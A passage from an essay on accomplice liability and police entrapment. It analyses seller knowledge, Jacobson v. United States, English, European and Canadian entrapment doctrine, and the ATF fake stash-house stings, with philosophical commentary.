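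The case against holding sellers responsible is strongest where their knowledge is vague or the crime is minor. If shopkeepers had to act on what they knew about their customers, they would have to investigate and judge them, and many innocent people would be refused goods and services because they looked suspicious. Fleming warned that "amateur law enforcement" could disrupt everyday life. The Knight Institute's *Supreme Court Rules in Two Major Social Media Cases* (2023) makes a related point, that platforms would take down lawful speech to avoid being sued. Fleming also mentioned that the state could instead license answering services and withdraw the licences of those that tolerated prostitution, or make it a crime in itself to supply prostitutes with such a service.

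In most trades, a victim can also sue a careless seller for negligence, without showing that the seller was anyone's accomplice. The gun statute bars most such suits. As The Volokh Conspiracy notes, Mexico had to argue aiding and abetting because it could not win by showing negligence alone. The purpose test therefore leaves a larger gap in liability for gun sellers than for other sellers, and the argument that regulators can fill it depends on legislators wanting it filled.

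A purpose test also gives a company a reason not to investigate its dealers, if it is safe as long as it doesn't know which ones are corrupt. A rule based on knowledge has the same problem and may make it worse, since a company that investigates acquires the knowledge that makes it liable. A duty to make reasonable checks avoids this problem, because a company that doesn't look has already broken it. Section 45, with its defence of reasonableness, therefore seems better than a bare rule about knowledge, though it still depends on what the seller believed and does not require him to find out.

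### How many buyers have to be burglars?

Suppose a shop sells 10,000 pairs of bolt cutters a year, at the normal price and without advice. The owner expects some buyers to use them in burglaries but cannot tell which buyers will. No judge in these cases set a percentage, so the table applies the judges' reasoning to facts they did not consider.

| Test | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 | 9 in 10 |
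|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, as in *Smith & Wesson* | No | No | Probably not | Doubtful without some step to promote burglary |
| Inference from the facts, as in *Lauria* | No | No | Arguable | Probably |
| Foresight as evidence, as in *Jogee* | No | No | Weak evidence of intention | Strong evidence, for a jury to weigh |
| Encouragement or a tailored product, borrowed from *Cox* | No | No | No | Probably not, as the cutters have ordinary uses |
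| Knowing help, judged buyer by buyer | No | No | Borderline | Probably |
| Knowing help, judged over all sales | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows differ because the owner can be surer that some buyer is a burglar than that any particular buyer is, as with the firm that leaves cash on a thousand desks. If one buyer in 10,000 is a burglar and buyers act independently, the chance that at least one of the year's 10,000 buyers is a burglar is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63 per cent. If one in 1,000 is a burglar, the chance is over 99.99 per cent, but a village shop that sells ten pairs a year to equally risky customers would have only a 1 per cent chance of serving one. Judging knowledge over all sales would therefore condemn the big shop but not the small one, although each sale is equally risky. It would also make almost every large manufacturer of knives, cars or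 kitchen chemicals an accomplice to some crime.

Judging buyer by buyer avoids this, and it also takes into account how many honest people the owner would have to turn away. If one buyer in 10,000 is a burglar, she would have to refuse 9,999 honest people to stop one burglar. If nine in ten are burglars, she would refuse only one honest person for every nine burglars, and she would need a good reason to go on selling. How good a reason she needs also depends on the harm. Few people would accept a one in 100 chance that a customer meant to poison a reservoir, even if the other 99 only wanted to kill rats.

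The owner's conduct can matter more than any of these percentages. If she gives discounts to customers who return every week with broken cutters, *Direct Sales* suggests that a court could convict her even if burglars make up a tiny part of her trade. If one man tells her which shop he plans to break into, the other 9,999 buyers no longer matter. *Bainbridge* would make her an accomplice in England if he carried out the plan, and Fleming's reasoning about serious crimes supports the same result. Under Learned Hand's formula, though, she could still argue that she only wanted the money from the sale.

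## Jacobson v. United States: twenty-six months of government mailings

The gunmakers and the shopkeeper with the bolt cutters would have done just as well if none of their customers had broken the law, but undercover officers usually need their target to break it so that they have someone to prosecute. American courts acquit some of the people officers draw into crime, on the ground of entrapment. Pierce could not use that defence because Wilson was a private person, but Keith Jacobson could because the people who tempted him worked for the federal government.

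According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), Jacobson was a 56-year-old veteran who farmed in Nebraska and supported his elderly father. In February 1984 he ordered two magazines and a brochure from an adult bookshop in California. The magazines contained photographs of naked preteen and teenage boys but showed no sexual activity. Receiving them was legal under federal and Nebraska law, and he testified that he had expected pictures of men aged 18 or over. Within three months Congress made it a crime to receive sexually explicit pictures of children by post. In the month the law changed, postal inspectors found his name on the bookshop's mailing list.

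### Five invented organisations and a pen pal

Over the next two and a half years, agents from the Postal Service and the Customs Service wrote to Jacobson under six false names to find out whether he would break the new law.

| Date | Supposed sender | What the agents sent | What Jacobson did |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1985 | American Hedonist Society | A letter claiming a right to read whatever one likes, with a membership form and a questionnaire | Joined, and gave the second-highest of four ratings to an item about preteens, but wrote that he opposed paedophilia |
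| May 1986 | Midlands Data Research | A letter seeking people interested in the young, worded so that it could mean minors or young adults | Asked for more information, said that he was interested in teenage sexuality, and asked for confidentiality |
| After May 1986 | Heartland Institute for a New Tomorrow | A second survey, then a letter about lobbying against laws on sexual conduct, with a future catalogue to pay for it | Reported an above-average but not high interest in preteen material, and wrote that freedom of the press was under attack |
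| Later | "Carl Long", a pen pal | Letters in which an inspector claimed to share Jacobson's tastes | Wrote twice, describing an interest in men in their late teens and early twenties, then stopped |
| Spring 1987 | Produit Outaouais | A brochure advertising illegal photographs | Placed an order, which the agents never filled |
| Spring 1987 | Far Eastern Trading Company | A letter mocking the "hysterical nonsense" about pornography, then a catalogue | Ordered an illegal magazine |

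The long gap after the first letter was an accident, and it ended when a new employee found Jacobson's name in a file. The Postal Service gave his name to the Customs Service, which ran Produit Outaouais. In the Far Eastern letter, the postal inspectors assured him that officials could not open his mail without a judge's permission and asked him to sign a statement that he was not a government agent trying to entrap the company.

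Officers arrested Jacobson after delivering a photocopy of the magazine. They found the two magazines from 1984 and the material the government had sent him in his house, but nothing else to suggest that he collected child pornography. At his trial he said he had wanted to see what all the trouble and hysteria was about. The jury convicted him and a divided appeals court upheld the verdict. In April 1992 the Supreme Court reversed it by five votes to four.

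### Inducement, then predisposition

The defence in federal courts has two steps.

1. **Inducement.** There must be evidence that government agents induced the defendant to commit the crime. Giving him an opportunity is not enough, so an officer who offers to buy drugs and arrests the seller has not entrapped him merely by asking.
2. **Predisposition.** If agents did induce the crime, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant was disposed to commit it before they first approached him. If it cannot, he goes free, even though he did everything that the statute forbids.

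A defendant can both deny the crime and plead entrapment, according to the Department of Justice's *Recent Entrapment Cases*, and a jury usually decides whether the plea succeeds. In Jacobson's case the government admitted inducement, so only predisposition was in dispute.

The Supreme Court first recognised the entrapment defence during Prohibition, in *Sorrells v. United States* (1932). In July 1930 an agent named Martin, posing as a tourist, visited Sorrells at home in North Carolina. The two men had served in the same army division in the First World War. Martin asked for liquor twice and got none. After they had talked about the war he asked again, and Sorrells went out, came back with half a gallon of whisky and sold it to him for five dollars. The prosecution called three witnesses who said Sorrells had a reputation as a rum runner, but it had no evidence that he had possessed or sold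 liquor before. The trial judge refused to let the jury consider entrapment and sentenced Sorrells to eighteen months. The Supreme Court held that the jury should have considered it, because there was enough evidence that Martin had created the crime by exploiting Sorrells's loyalty to a fellow veteran.

The facts in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sherman v. United States* (1958) are worse. In 1951 an informer named Kalchinian met Sherman at a doctor's office where both were apparently seeking a cure for drug addiction. Kalchinian said his treatment wasn't working and asked Sherman where he could get drugs. Sherman refused, then avoided the subject, and gave in only after repeated requests. He shared the drugs he bought, apparently without making a profit, and seems to have started using again himself. Kalchinian then told federal agents that he had found them another seller. Sherman received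 a ten-year sentence.

The prosecution pointed to Sherman's convictions for selling drugs in 1942 and possessing them in 1946. The justices thought these were too old to prove that he was ready to sell in 1951, especially since he was trying to give up drugs. Chief Justice Earl Warren said that courts must distinguish a trap for the "unwary innocent" from a trap for the "unwary criminal".

### When to measure predisposition

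The justices disagreed mainly about when Jacobson had to be predisposed to break the law. Justice Byron White, writing for the majority, chose January 1985, when the government sent its first letter. He accepted that Jacobson was predisposed by May 1987, but held that the prosecution had not proved that this predisposition was independent of two years of government attention.

White found little evidence of predisposition from before January 1985. Jacobson's 1984 order was lawful, and a person who does something while it is legal may well stop when Congress forbids it, since most people obey even laws they dislike. His later survey answers showed his tastes and opinions, but not a willingness to commit this crime. The agents also kept presenting pornography as a matter of individual rights and censorship, which White thought put substantial pressure on Jacobson to order the material as part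 of a fight for freedom.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, dissenting, would have measured predisposition in the spring of 1987, when agents first suggested something illegal. Jacobson received two such offers, accepted both, and each time wrote that he might buy more. Nobody begged him or appealed to friendship, as Martin and Kalchinian had. He could have thrown the letters away, and the two catalogues did not link his purchase to any political cause. She also defended the surveys, because an unexpected offer of illegal pornography might have shocked people who had no interest in it.

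O'Connor feared that under White's rule every defendant would blame something an agent had done before making the offer. A man who took a bribe could say that hearing how much money was available had made him want it. She also worried that lower courts would require the police to have evidence against a person before contacting him. White denied that ordinary stings were at risk. He wrote that if the agents had simply offered Jacobson the material and Jacobson had promptly ordered it, the entrapment defence would probably not even have reached the jury.

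White's date for judging predisposition seems better. If only the moment of the offer counted, agents could spend years persuading a man that a law was illegitimate, make him one offer, and treat his acceptance as proof that he had been predisposed all along. But O'Connor is right that the persuasion was mild. Feinberg's comparison with a trigger supports her, because if a few letters can set a person off, most of the impulse was already his.

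The result also depended on the burden of proof. White thought Jacobson would probably never have broken the law if left alone, but he needed to find only that the prosecutors had failed to prove the opposite.

### What would he have done without the letters?

The predisposition test assumes that the state's responsibility depends on what the target would have done without its involvement. If Jacobson would have bought illegal material anyway, the agents merely caught him; otherwise, they turned a law-abiding man into an offender. The test therefore relies on a counterfactual about someone who was free to act either way.

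Molina thought that God knew, through middle knowledge, what people would freely do in any circumstances, but a jury has only evidence. The jury's problem is also the reverse of the one in Welty's story, where the man with the living gun knows what Bullet Bill would do if fired. Jurors in an entrapment case know what the target did after the agents solicited him, and must decide what he would have done if they had left him alone.

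"Left alone" could mean that Jacobson lives his ordinary life in Nebraska, where a real dealer might never have found him, or that a real dealer sends him the catalogue without the two years of letters. A man who would buy from any dealer who wrote to him, but to whom no dealer would ever write, is innocent in the first case and predisposed in the second. White seems to use both meanings. He says that Jacobson, left to himself, would probably have stayed within the law, but also that accepting a simple offer at once would have shown predisposition. Accepting an offer shows how a person responds to offers, but not that anyone else would have made him one.

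The best evidence of predisposition is what the target did when no agent was involved. In *United States v. Russell* (1973), an undercover agent supplied a group of drug makers with a scarce ingredient in return for half of what they produced. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that the group had made the drug before he arrived and had found more of the ingredient elsewhere by the time he came back a month later. Richard Russell, a member of the group, conceded that he might have been predisposed. The inspectors in Jacobson's case could have looked for similar evidence, but they never checked whether anyone besides the government was sending him suspicious mail.

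Without such evidence, prosecutors rely on the target's response to the offer, and persuasion makes that response less informative. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 50 of the 1,000 people on a mailing list are ready to buy illegal material. Agents send everyone a catalogue without any preparation, and 90 per cent of the ready people and 2 per cent of the others place an order. That makes 45 ready buyers and 19 others, so about 70 per cent of those who order were ready. Now suppose the agents first spend two years telling everyone that the law is an outrage, and the proportions rise to 96 and 20 per cent. The orders then come from 48 ready buyers and 190 others, so only about 20 per cent were ready. An order is therefore much weaker evidence of readiness after a campaign than before one, which supports White's refusal to rely on Jacobson's eagerness in 1987.

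Luke William Hunt, a philosopher who used to be an FBI special agent, doubts that any evidence would be good enough. In the Blog of the APA's *The Possible World Defense*, he imagines Michael, who has given up sugary coffee on his doctor's advice. A café owner tempts him back with a specially made drink and excuses himself by saying that Michael would have bought one somewhere else. Hunt thinks the predisposition test gives the police the same excuse, and he raises four problems with it:

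- Philosophers disagree about what possible but unreal situations are.
- Even if there are facts about such situations, it is unclear how a jury could know them beyond reasonable doubt.
- People's behaviour varies with small changes in circumstances, perhaps even with what they ate for breakfast. Labelling someone "predisposed" also treats him as incapable of responsible choice.
- Officers in stings do things that would otherwise be crimes, and a test that looks into the target's mind hardly examines whether those tactics were reasonable.

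The disagreement about possible situations is not a serious obstacle, because courts already use counterfactuals in the but-for test without a theory of what possible situations are. The problem of knowledge is more serious, because a claim about a free choice is harder to prove than a claim about a falling brick. Hunt's concern about responsibility is the hardest to answer. If the law treats Jacobson as able to refuse the catalogue, it should also treat a man with a criminal record as able to refuse it. Yet the predisposition test lets officers press the second man harder, on the assumption that he would have given in to someone anyway.

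### Two men, the same letters

Suppose the agents had sent the same letters on the same days to a second farmer, Dale, who had been buying illegal material from dealers for years. Both men order the magazine in May 1987. Under the predisposition test, only Dale goes to prison, although the agents treated both men identically.

Justice Felix Frankfurter used a similar pair of suspects in his separate opinion in *Sherman*, which three other justices joined. He argued that if the police solicit two people in the same way, one should not go to jail just because he has a criminal record. He thought it was a fiction that Congress had silently exempted people whom officers tempt. In his view, an entrapped person is guilty, but courts should refuse to convict him because of the government's methods. He would ask whether those methods were likely to draw in only people who were ready to commit the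 crime, or also people who would normally resist. He wanted judges, not juries, to decide this so that the police could learn from the rulings what they may do.

Lawyers call this the objective test and call the one based on predisposition the subjective test. The commentary reproduced by Chan Robles, a Philippine law website, cites the Model Penal Code in support of the objective test. *Rethinking Entrapment* (Colquitt, 2004) found that only a minority of American jurisdictions used it. Courts in some other countries, including England, also focus on what the police did.

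The Supreme Court considered the objective test again in *Russell* and rejected it. Justice William Rehnquist saw no reason to free a man who had planned and committed a crime merely because the agents' offer might have seduced somebody else. He also quoted Learned Hand's warning that if prosecutors could not answer a claim of inducement, they might never convict anyone of crimes committed in secret. But Hand's warning is mainly an objection to banning inducement altogether, and Frankfurter would still have allowed officers to pose as buyers and make ordinary offers.

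Frankfurter's test also requires a counterfactual, because a judge has to estimate how ordinary people would respond to the same treatment. That is easier than estimating what one man would have done, since it concerns a group and records of earlier stings could help. But the test might not have helped Jacobson. If O'Connor is right that the letters were easy to ignore, a judge could decide that they would tempt few people who were not already interested, and both farmers would go to prison.

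Comparing the two farmers shows that the predisposition test measures the effect of what the agents did, not how badly they behaved. If the agents knew nothing about either man's history, their decision to write was equally good or bad in both cases, but it did more harm in Jacobson's because Dale was already buying. The test does not measure freedom either. Jacobson was under the same pressure as Dale, and he may have found it easier to refuse, since he had no established habit to overcome.

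### Gerald Dworkin on creating crime

The American philosopher Gerald Dworkin objects to the agents' conduct itself. He argues that the law forbids certain acts, so an officer who encourages someone to commit one of them contradicts the law. Dworkin calls this unfair to the citizen and "conceptually incoherent".

Yaffe objects that urging a crime is different from calling it legal. This seems to defeat the argument if Dworkin means that the officer contradicts the law. In the Far Eastern letter, for example, the agents suggested that Jacobson *ought* to be allowed to buy the magazine, but their references to customs officials and prying eyes made it fairly plain that he was not.

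Hill, McLeod and Tanyi (2022), in *What Is the Incoherence Objection to Legal Entrapment?*, offer a better version of Dworkin's objection. Dworkin denies that he means a literal contradiction, and they suggest that the conflict is between two aims. An officer's job is to get people to obey the law, but an officer who entraps a man intends him to break it. Nobody can achieve both aims with the same person at the same time.

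They also hold that an officer creates a crime only by procuring it, which takes communication. They reject the usual account, that an officer creates a crime if it would not have happened without him, because by that standard a burglar's grandparents create his burglaries. Making a crime more likely is not enough either, or a policewoman who poses as a potential victim would create any attack on her. Their account does not depend on what the target would otherwise have done, so on their account the agents created Dale's crime as well as Jacobson's.

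An officer could reply that he wants less crime overall, and that one controlled offence may prevent many real ones. Liguori's father, who leaves his son a chance to steal so that he can correct him, has the same defence. The defence works for Dale because his arrest would stop his purchases from real dealers. It works for Jacobson only if the agents had good reason to think that he was also buying from real dealers. Dale's history therefore matters after all, but only because the agents might have known it when they decided to write, not because it suggests what he would have done without them.

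In a footnote, White quotes 1980 government guidelines for FBI undercover work that take this approach. Under them, agents should offer an inducement only if they have a reasonable indication that the person is involved in similar crime, or if they have designed the operation to attract people who are. Frankfurter would have disagreed, because he thought that even reasonable police suspicions should not widen what the police may do to a person.

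### After the acquittal

A successful entrapment defence acquits the target, and the only consequence for the officers is that they lose the conviction. Officers who run approved stings seldom face much risk of criminal liability. In *Russell* the justices observed that the undercover agent had committed no crime, and Hunt explains that the FBI calls the acts it authorises "otherwise illegal activity".

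Unlike the £200 taken from the desk, blame is not a fixed amount, so clearing Jacobson does not pass his share to the inspectors. If a real dealer had written the letters, Jacobson would have been just as much to blame but would have had no defence, a puzzle that Yaffe calls private entrapment. An acquittal is therefore better understood as a limit on the state's right to punish him.

On that understanding, the state should have to answer for Dale's case too. Prosecutors reply that he would have committed the crime anyway. American courts accept that argument from the state, though they would reject it from a private arranger. Wilson, for example, could not have defended himself by proving that Pierce would have found a ladder.

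Losing the conviction is a suitable penalty for officers whose aim was to convict, but it may not affect an informer at all. Kalchinian was awaiting sentence for selling drugs when he approached Sherman. In 1952, after a prosecutor told the judge how cooperative he had been, he was rewarded with a suspended sentence. The Supreme Court threw out Sherman's conviction six years later.

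## R v Looseley and the invented robberies: judging the police who arrange the crime

Justice Frankfurter never persuaded a majority of the US Supreme Court to judge entrapment by what the police did, but Britain's highest court came close to his view in October 2001. In *R v Looseley*, the House of Lords considered the cases of two men who had supplied heroin to undercover officers, and let the prosecution of only one of them stand.

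The police suspected Looseley of dealing drugs. An officer posing as a buyer contacted him and agreed a price, and Looseley supplied him with heroin on three occasions. Looseley pleaded guilty after the trial judge refused to halt the case, according to the Law Gazette's *Entrapment by undercover police officers*.

The other man had bought cheap "contraband" cigarettes from undercover officers, who then asked whether he could get them some "brown", meaning heroin. *Sang is Dead, Loosely Speaking* (Bronitt, 2002) recounts that the officers overcame his reluctance with more cheap cigarettes and many conversations, and that he twice brought them heroin in April 1999. The trial judge halted the prosecution because the officers had instigated a crime that would not otherwise have happened. The Court of Appeal disagreed in *Attorney General's reference No 3 of 2000* (2001), but the House of Lords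 held that the judge had been entitled to halt the prosecution.

### Halting the trial

About twenty years earlier, in *R v Sang*, the same court had held that entrapment could only reduce the sentence. Lord Diplock reasoned that many people commit crimes at someone else's suggestion, and that they are no less guilty if that person turns out to be a policeman. Lord Fraser, like the New York judges of 1864, compared the defence to Eve's excuse that the serpent had beguiled her.

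The judges in *Looseley* accepted that entrapped people are guilty. They relied on a separate power to *stay*, or permanently halt, a prosecution that would abuse the court's process. Lord Nicholls thought it unacceptable for the state to lure people into crime and then use the courts to punish them. Excluding the officers' evidence would not have met this objection, because an entrapped person can have a fair trial at which every witness tells the truth. According to a passage reproduced in *Police Entrapment is no defence to Criminal Act*, the judges asked instead whether the case "should have been brought at all".

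This gives a simpler answer than Yaffe's to the puzzle of private entrapment. The state prosecutes a crime that its own agents brought about only when an officer does the tempting, and Lord Nicholls called this the crucial difference between entrapment and other instigated crimes. A man whose neighbour talks him into selling heroin has a grievance against the neighbour but not against the court.

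### What counts as an ordinary opportunity

Lord Nicholls asked whether the police had done more than offer an "unexceptional opportunity to commit a crime". In one of his examples, plain-clothes officers bought single cans of lager from a shopkeeper who was not licensed to sell them. In another, they hailed a taxi outside the area where its driver could legally pick up passengers. Any customer might have done the same. At the other extreme, he imagined an officer who badgers a vulnerable addict for drugs, offering more and more money until the addict gives in.

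Between these extremes, judges have to consider the kind of offence, the reason for the operation, and how far the police took part. Lord Hoffmann warned against relying on a simple distinction between active and passive officers. Drug dealers are wary of strangers, so an officer may have to play a part and show some persistence to buy from one.

The judges also rejected the American idea that a person's predisposition, which decided Jacobson's case, can defeat a claim of entrapment. Lord Nicholls wrote that predisposition "does not negative misuse of state power", and Lord Hoffmann worried that people with criminal records would become fair game for ever. An English court would therefore have no reason to treat Dale, the farmer who was already buying illegal material, differently from Jacobson merely because of his habits, though it could do so if the police had known about those habits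 and acted because of them.

The cigarettes mattered in the second case because people who want heroin normally just pay for it, without first spending weeks supplying the seller with cheap tobacco. But the line between an ordinary purchase and an improper inducement is hard to draw. In a 2013 appeal published by the National Archives, lawyers for a Ms Moore argued that officers had made her dependent on cheap goods that she could resell, although nobody suspected her of drug offences, and had then asked where they could get cocaine. The trial judge refused a stay, and she pleaded guilty.

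### Whom may the police approach?

Three years before *Looseley*, the European Court of Human Rights decided *Teixeira de Castro v Portugal*. Two undercover officers hoped that a small-time drug user would lead them to his supplier. He could not find the supplier, but he mentioned Teixeira de Castro as someone who might be able to get heroin. The officers went to Teixeira de Castro's home and asked for 20 grams, and he fetched it from somebody else. The court held that Teixeira de Castro's conviction violated his right to a fair trial. The officers had acted without a judge's supervision, had no good reason to suspect him of dealing, and had not confined themselves to investigating "in an essentially passive manner".

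The Court of Appeal found this hard to follow. Teixeira de Castro seemed to have freely agreed to supply two men at the price they offered, and it was not obvious why his trial was unfair because the buyers were police. The decision is easier to defend if the officers were at fault for approaching him at all. He was free to refuse, but they had only an acquaintance's guess that he might say yes.

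Canada's Supreme Court built its rule around that point in *R v Mack* (1988). It held that police entrap someone if they offer him a chance to commit a crime without either reasonable suspicion that he is already involved in crime or a genuine inquiry, such as one into a place where drug dealing is common. Even with good grounds, they entrap him if they go beyond offering the chance and induce him to take it. An informer pursued Mack, a former drug user, for six months, and Mack repeatedly refused. The informer took him for a walk in the woods and showed him a gun, and an undercover officer later showed him $50,000 in cash. The court stayed the prosecution.

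In *R v Ahmad* (2020) the Canadian judges applied the rule to telephone numbers. Officers had unconfirmed tips that certain numbers belonged to drug dealers, and called them. By five votes to four, the court held that a bare tip was not reasonable suspicion, but that an officer could acquire suspicion during the call before offering to buy. An officer told Ahmad that a friend had said Ahmad could help him out, and named a drug only after Ahmad asked what he needed. The court upheld Ahmad's conviction. In a companion case, the officer asked Williams for drugs before hearing anything that suggested he was a dealer, and the court halted that prosecution.

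An officer can follow this rule while he is on the phone, when he cannot know whether a jury will later find that the man was predisposed. The result may still look arbitrary, because only a few seconds of conversation separated the two men.

### Robbing a house that does not exist

In 2009 the American Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) sent a paid informant into bars around Phoenix, Arizona, to look for people willing to commit a robbery. He found Shavor Simpson and asked whether he was interested in putting together a crew to rob a house that might have drugs in it. An undercover agent then told Simpson that he was a courier for Mexican drug dealers and wanted revenge because they underpaid him. Simpson planned to bring one accomplice. The agent warned that two men might be outnumbered, so Simpson recruited more.

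Five men turned up with four loaded guns and followed the agent to a warehouse, where officers arrested them. The stash house, as police call such a place, was invented, along with the dealers and the cocaine. A jury convicted four of the men of a gun offence and of conspiring to possess cocaine in order to distribute it.

The defendants asked the courts to throw out the case because the government's conduct was outrageous, a ground that *United States v. Russell* had left open. In *United States v. Black* (2013), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused by two votes to one. American Free Press' *Entrapment Approved by Appeals Court*, a polemic against the ruling, quotes both sides. The majority acknowledged that the ATF had been "trolling for targets" and had not infiltrated a gang it already suspected. But it said the men were eager and had joined the conspiracy without "any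 great inducement or pressure". Judge John Noonan, dissenting, objected that the court was letting the government tempt people engaged in innocent activity into serious crime.

Each of them has a point. Law-abiding people do not bring a loaded gun to a meeting about robbing drug dealers, so the men's response is good evidence that they were dangerous. But under the Canadian rule, the operation would already have been improper at the bar, before anyone responded, unless the ATF could show that robbers gathered in those bars.

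The amount of cocaine in the agent's story also determined the minimum sentence. Federal law sets a minimum of ten years for conspiring to distribute five kilograms or more of cocaine, and five years for 500 grams or more. An agent who says the house holds six kilograms rather than four therefore adds five years to the crew's minimum. The gun offence adds at least five more. In 2012 Judge Richard Posner, dissenting in part from a Chicago decision, complained that police used these stings to attribute more drugs to people and so lengthen their sentences. Agents can reply that a real stash house holds a lot of cocaine and that a robber would not believe a story about a small amount. That explains why agents name large amounts, but not why a judge should base a sentence on a figure that an agent made up.

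*USA Today* counted more than 600 people charged after such stings. In Chicago, lawyers from a University of Chicago clinic challenged a dozen cases, arguing that the ATF had picked its targets by race. Jeffrey Fagan, a Columbia law professor who testified for the defence, studied 94 people charged in the Chicago area between 2006 and 2013, of whom 74 (79 per cent) were black. He compared them with local people whose criminal records would have met the ATF's criteria, and concluded that the criteria could not explain the disparity. The government's expert objected that a criminal record does not show that someone would rob a stash house.

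The dispute over the comparison group matters a great deal. If 60 per cent of the people willing to commit such a robbery were black and agents chose among them at random, the chance of 74 or more black defendants out of 94 would be well under one in a thousand. If the proportion were 75 per cent, the chance would be about one in four. Both calculations overstate the evidence, because crew members also recruited one another, as Simpson did, so the 94 defendants do not represent 94 separate choices by the ATF.

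Nine federal judges in Chicago heard the evidence together in December 2017. The following March, Chief Judge Rubén Castillo held that the defendants before him had not met the demanding standard for proving selective enforcement, but he urged the government to abandon the stings. Prosecutors then offered plea deals without the long minimum sentences, and many defendants had no more time to serve.

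### A definition that leaves the verdict open

Judges who ask whether a defendant was entrapped are usually asking at the same time whether the police behaved badly. Hill, McLeod and Tanyi (2017), in *The Concept of Entrapment*, separate the two questions, much as we can establish that someone killed a person before deciding whether it was murder. They hold that law-enforcement entrapment occurs when five conditions are met:

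1. **An officer, or someone acting for one, plans that the target commit an act.** An informer such as Kalchinian counts if the police have asked him to do it. If a journalist or a vigilante sets the trap, they call it civil entrapment.
2. **The act is of a criminal type.** In civil entrapment it may instead be immoral or merely embarrassing.
3. **The officer procures the act** by solicitation, persuasion or incitement. A police decoy who merely looks easy to rob does not meet this condition, and nor does an officer who supplies a weapon without suggesting its use.
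4. **The officer intends that evidence should link the act to the target.** Gerald Dworkin had required that the officer be able to observe the crime. But an officer might miss it because of a car accident and find the thief through fibres caught on a screw, or might rely on the target's confessing.
5. **The officer intends that he or someone else should be able to prosecute or expose the target.** Without this condition, a corrupt policeman who persuaded a colleague to join his protection racket would have entrapped him.

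They leave out two conditions that other writers include. An officer need not deceive anyone, since he may just not mention his job. It also doesn't matter whether the target would otherwise have obeyed the law. If a seasoned criminal was about to recruit the same man but fled when he saw the officer coming, the officer still entrapped him.

On this definition, the officer who bought heroin from Looseley entrapped him, although the House of Lords found nothing improper in the purchase. Hill and colleagues require the target to perform the planned act. Nobody could rob the house in Phoenix, because it did not exist, so the crime that the agents procured was the conspiracy.

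### Asking, tempting and testing

Hill and colleagues hold that entrapment is harder to justify than intentional temptation, which is harder to justify than virtue testing. They also argue that asking someone to do wrong allies the asker with that wrong. They apply this even to a junior officer who disapproves of entrapment but has orders to ask suspected dealers for drugs. He picks people who will probably refuse, so he may never entrap anyone, but he still asks people to do something he thinks they should not do.

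Temptation is worse than virtue testing because the tempter wants the other person to feel the urge to do wrong. Someone who tests a colleague hoping he will pass usually does nothing wrong, unless the test is trivial and failure would be disastrous. A test can be justified even if the tester does not expect it to prevent wrongdoing. Hill and colleagues imagine a police chief who believes his officers are honest and leaves money around the station to prove it, because the town will riot if he cannot.

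The ranking holds only when other things are equal, and in police work they rarely are. The Court of Appeal describes a 1993 case in which officers left out a van containing dummy cigarette cartons and charged the men who took them. The officers had not asked anyone to take the cartons, so they seem to have tested or tempted the thieves without entrapping them. The courts found nothing unfair in this. Yet the van might have tempted anyone who passed, whereas the officer who rang Looseley approached a man the police already suspected. If the aim is to avoid turning honest people into criminals, asking a suspect for heroin can be the better method.

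### Procuring a crime in order to punish it

The Phoenix sting looks like a clear example of what Dworkin calls incoherent, since the state encouraged the crime it then punished. Dworkin seems to object only when police lack good reason to think the target already commits such crimes, because they are then creating crime when they should be detecting it. But an officer can create and detect a crime at once, by procuring a sale and recording it.

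The version that Hill and colleagues prefer, in which the officer's aim conflicts with his job of getting people to obey the law, avoids this problem but needs a strong premise. Police have no duty to prevent every crime they can. They may coherently let a gang's errand boy get away with something small in order to find his boss. This version can therefore condemn every case of entrapment only if police may never create a crime, however many others this would prevent. That rule would severely restrict undercover work, because officers who join a gang often have to help with its crimes to avoid discovery.

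Few people would accept so strict a rule, so the police can still use the defence that works for Dale, which is that catching someone who would have offended anyway prevents later crimes. This defence is much weaker for the invented robberies. Simpson's quick acceptance shows that he would rob a stash house if a courier offered him the chance, but not that a real courier would have come looking for a partner in a Phoenix bar. Even if he would have robbed some house eventually, nothing suggests that it would have held more than five kilograms of cocaine, so the defence cannot justify the extra years that came from the agent's figure. It also does not answer the complaint in Chicago. If agents had chosen only people who would have offended anyway, but had looked for them mainly among black men, those men could object to being singled out without denying their guilt.

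Courts face a similar conflict. Andrew Ashworth, an English criminal lawyer, argues that judges cannot consistently uphold the rule of law while relying on methods that violate it. A stay removes that inconsistency because the state no longer punishes the crime it procured, but it does not undo the crime.

### One request, then ten

Suppose a plain-clothes officer stops a man outside a railway station and offers him the usual price to get some heroin. The police know nothing about the man and have no reason to suspect people at that station. In one version he agrees at once and fetches the heroin from an acquaintance. In the other he refuses nine times over a fortnight and gives in at the tenth request.

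| Approach | He agrees at the first request | He agrees at the tenth |
|---|---|---|
| England, *Looseley* | Doubtful: the request was ordinary, but the police had no reason to choose him | Stay likely |
| European Court, *Teixeira* | Probably an unfair trial | Unfair trial |
| Canada, *Mack* and *Ahmad* | Entrapment, because the police had no reasonable suspicion | Entrapment, and probably inducement as well |
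| US federal courts | No entrapment | He goes free unless prosecutors prove predisposition |
| Frankfurter's test | Probably no entrapment | Depends on whether such pressure would sway people who normally resist |
| Hill and colleagues' definition | Entrapment | Entrapment |

If the police had solid evidence that the man was a dealer, the single request would be lawful under all of these tests. The ten requests would be harder to judge. Lord Hoffmann would allow some persistence with a dealer, but a cautious dealer and a frightened amateur may refuse in the same words, so a recording of the nine refusals might not show which the man was. Judges would have to rely on what the police knew beforehand.

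Lawyers can even dispute whether an officer made a request. LCCSA's *Practice and Procedure*, a digest for London defence lawyers, describes an appeal by a woman who said she had committed her offence because of police requests. The judge found that the officer had asked only for information and that she had volunteered to contact a dealer, and the appeal court upheld his refusal to stay the case. Hill and colleagues would probably give a different answer, since they count even a heavy hint as procurement.

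The American approach has a gap when officers ask many people once each. Suppose, to invent a figure, that one in 100 people who have never sold drugs would fetch heroin for a stranger who asked politely. An officer who asked 1,000 of them would turn about ten into drug suppliers. None of the ten could show inducement, because he put no pressure on them. Yet a man who gave in at the tenth request might go free.

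## Milgram's obedience studies and how people divide the blame

An officer who asks 1,000 strangers for heroin can estimate how many will fetch it without knowing which ones. In the early 1960s Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, could similarly estimate how many men would keep giving electric shocks to a stranger who wanted them to stop. Milgram told the men only afterwards that the shocks were fake.

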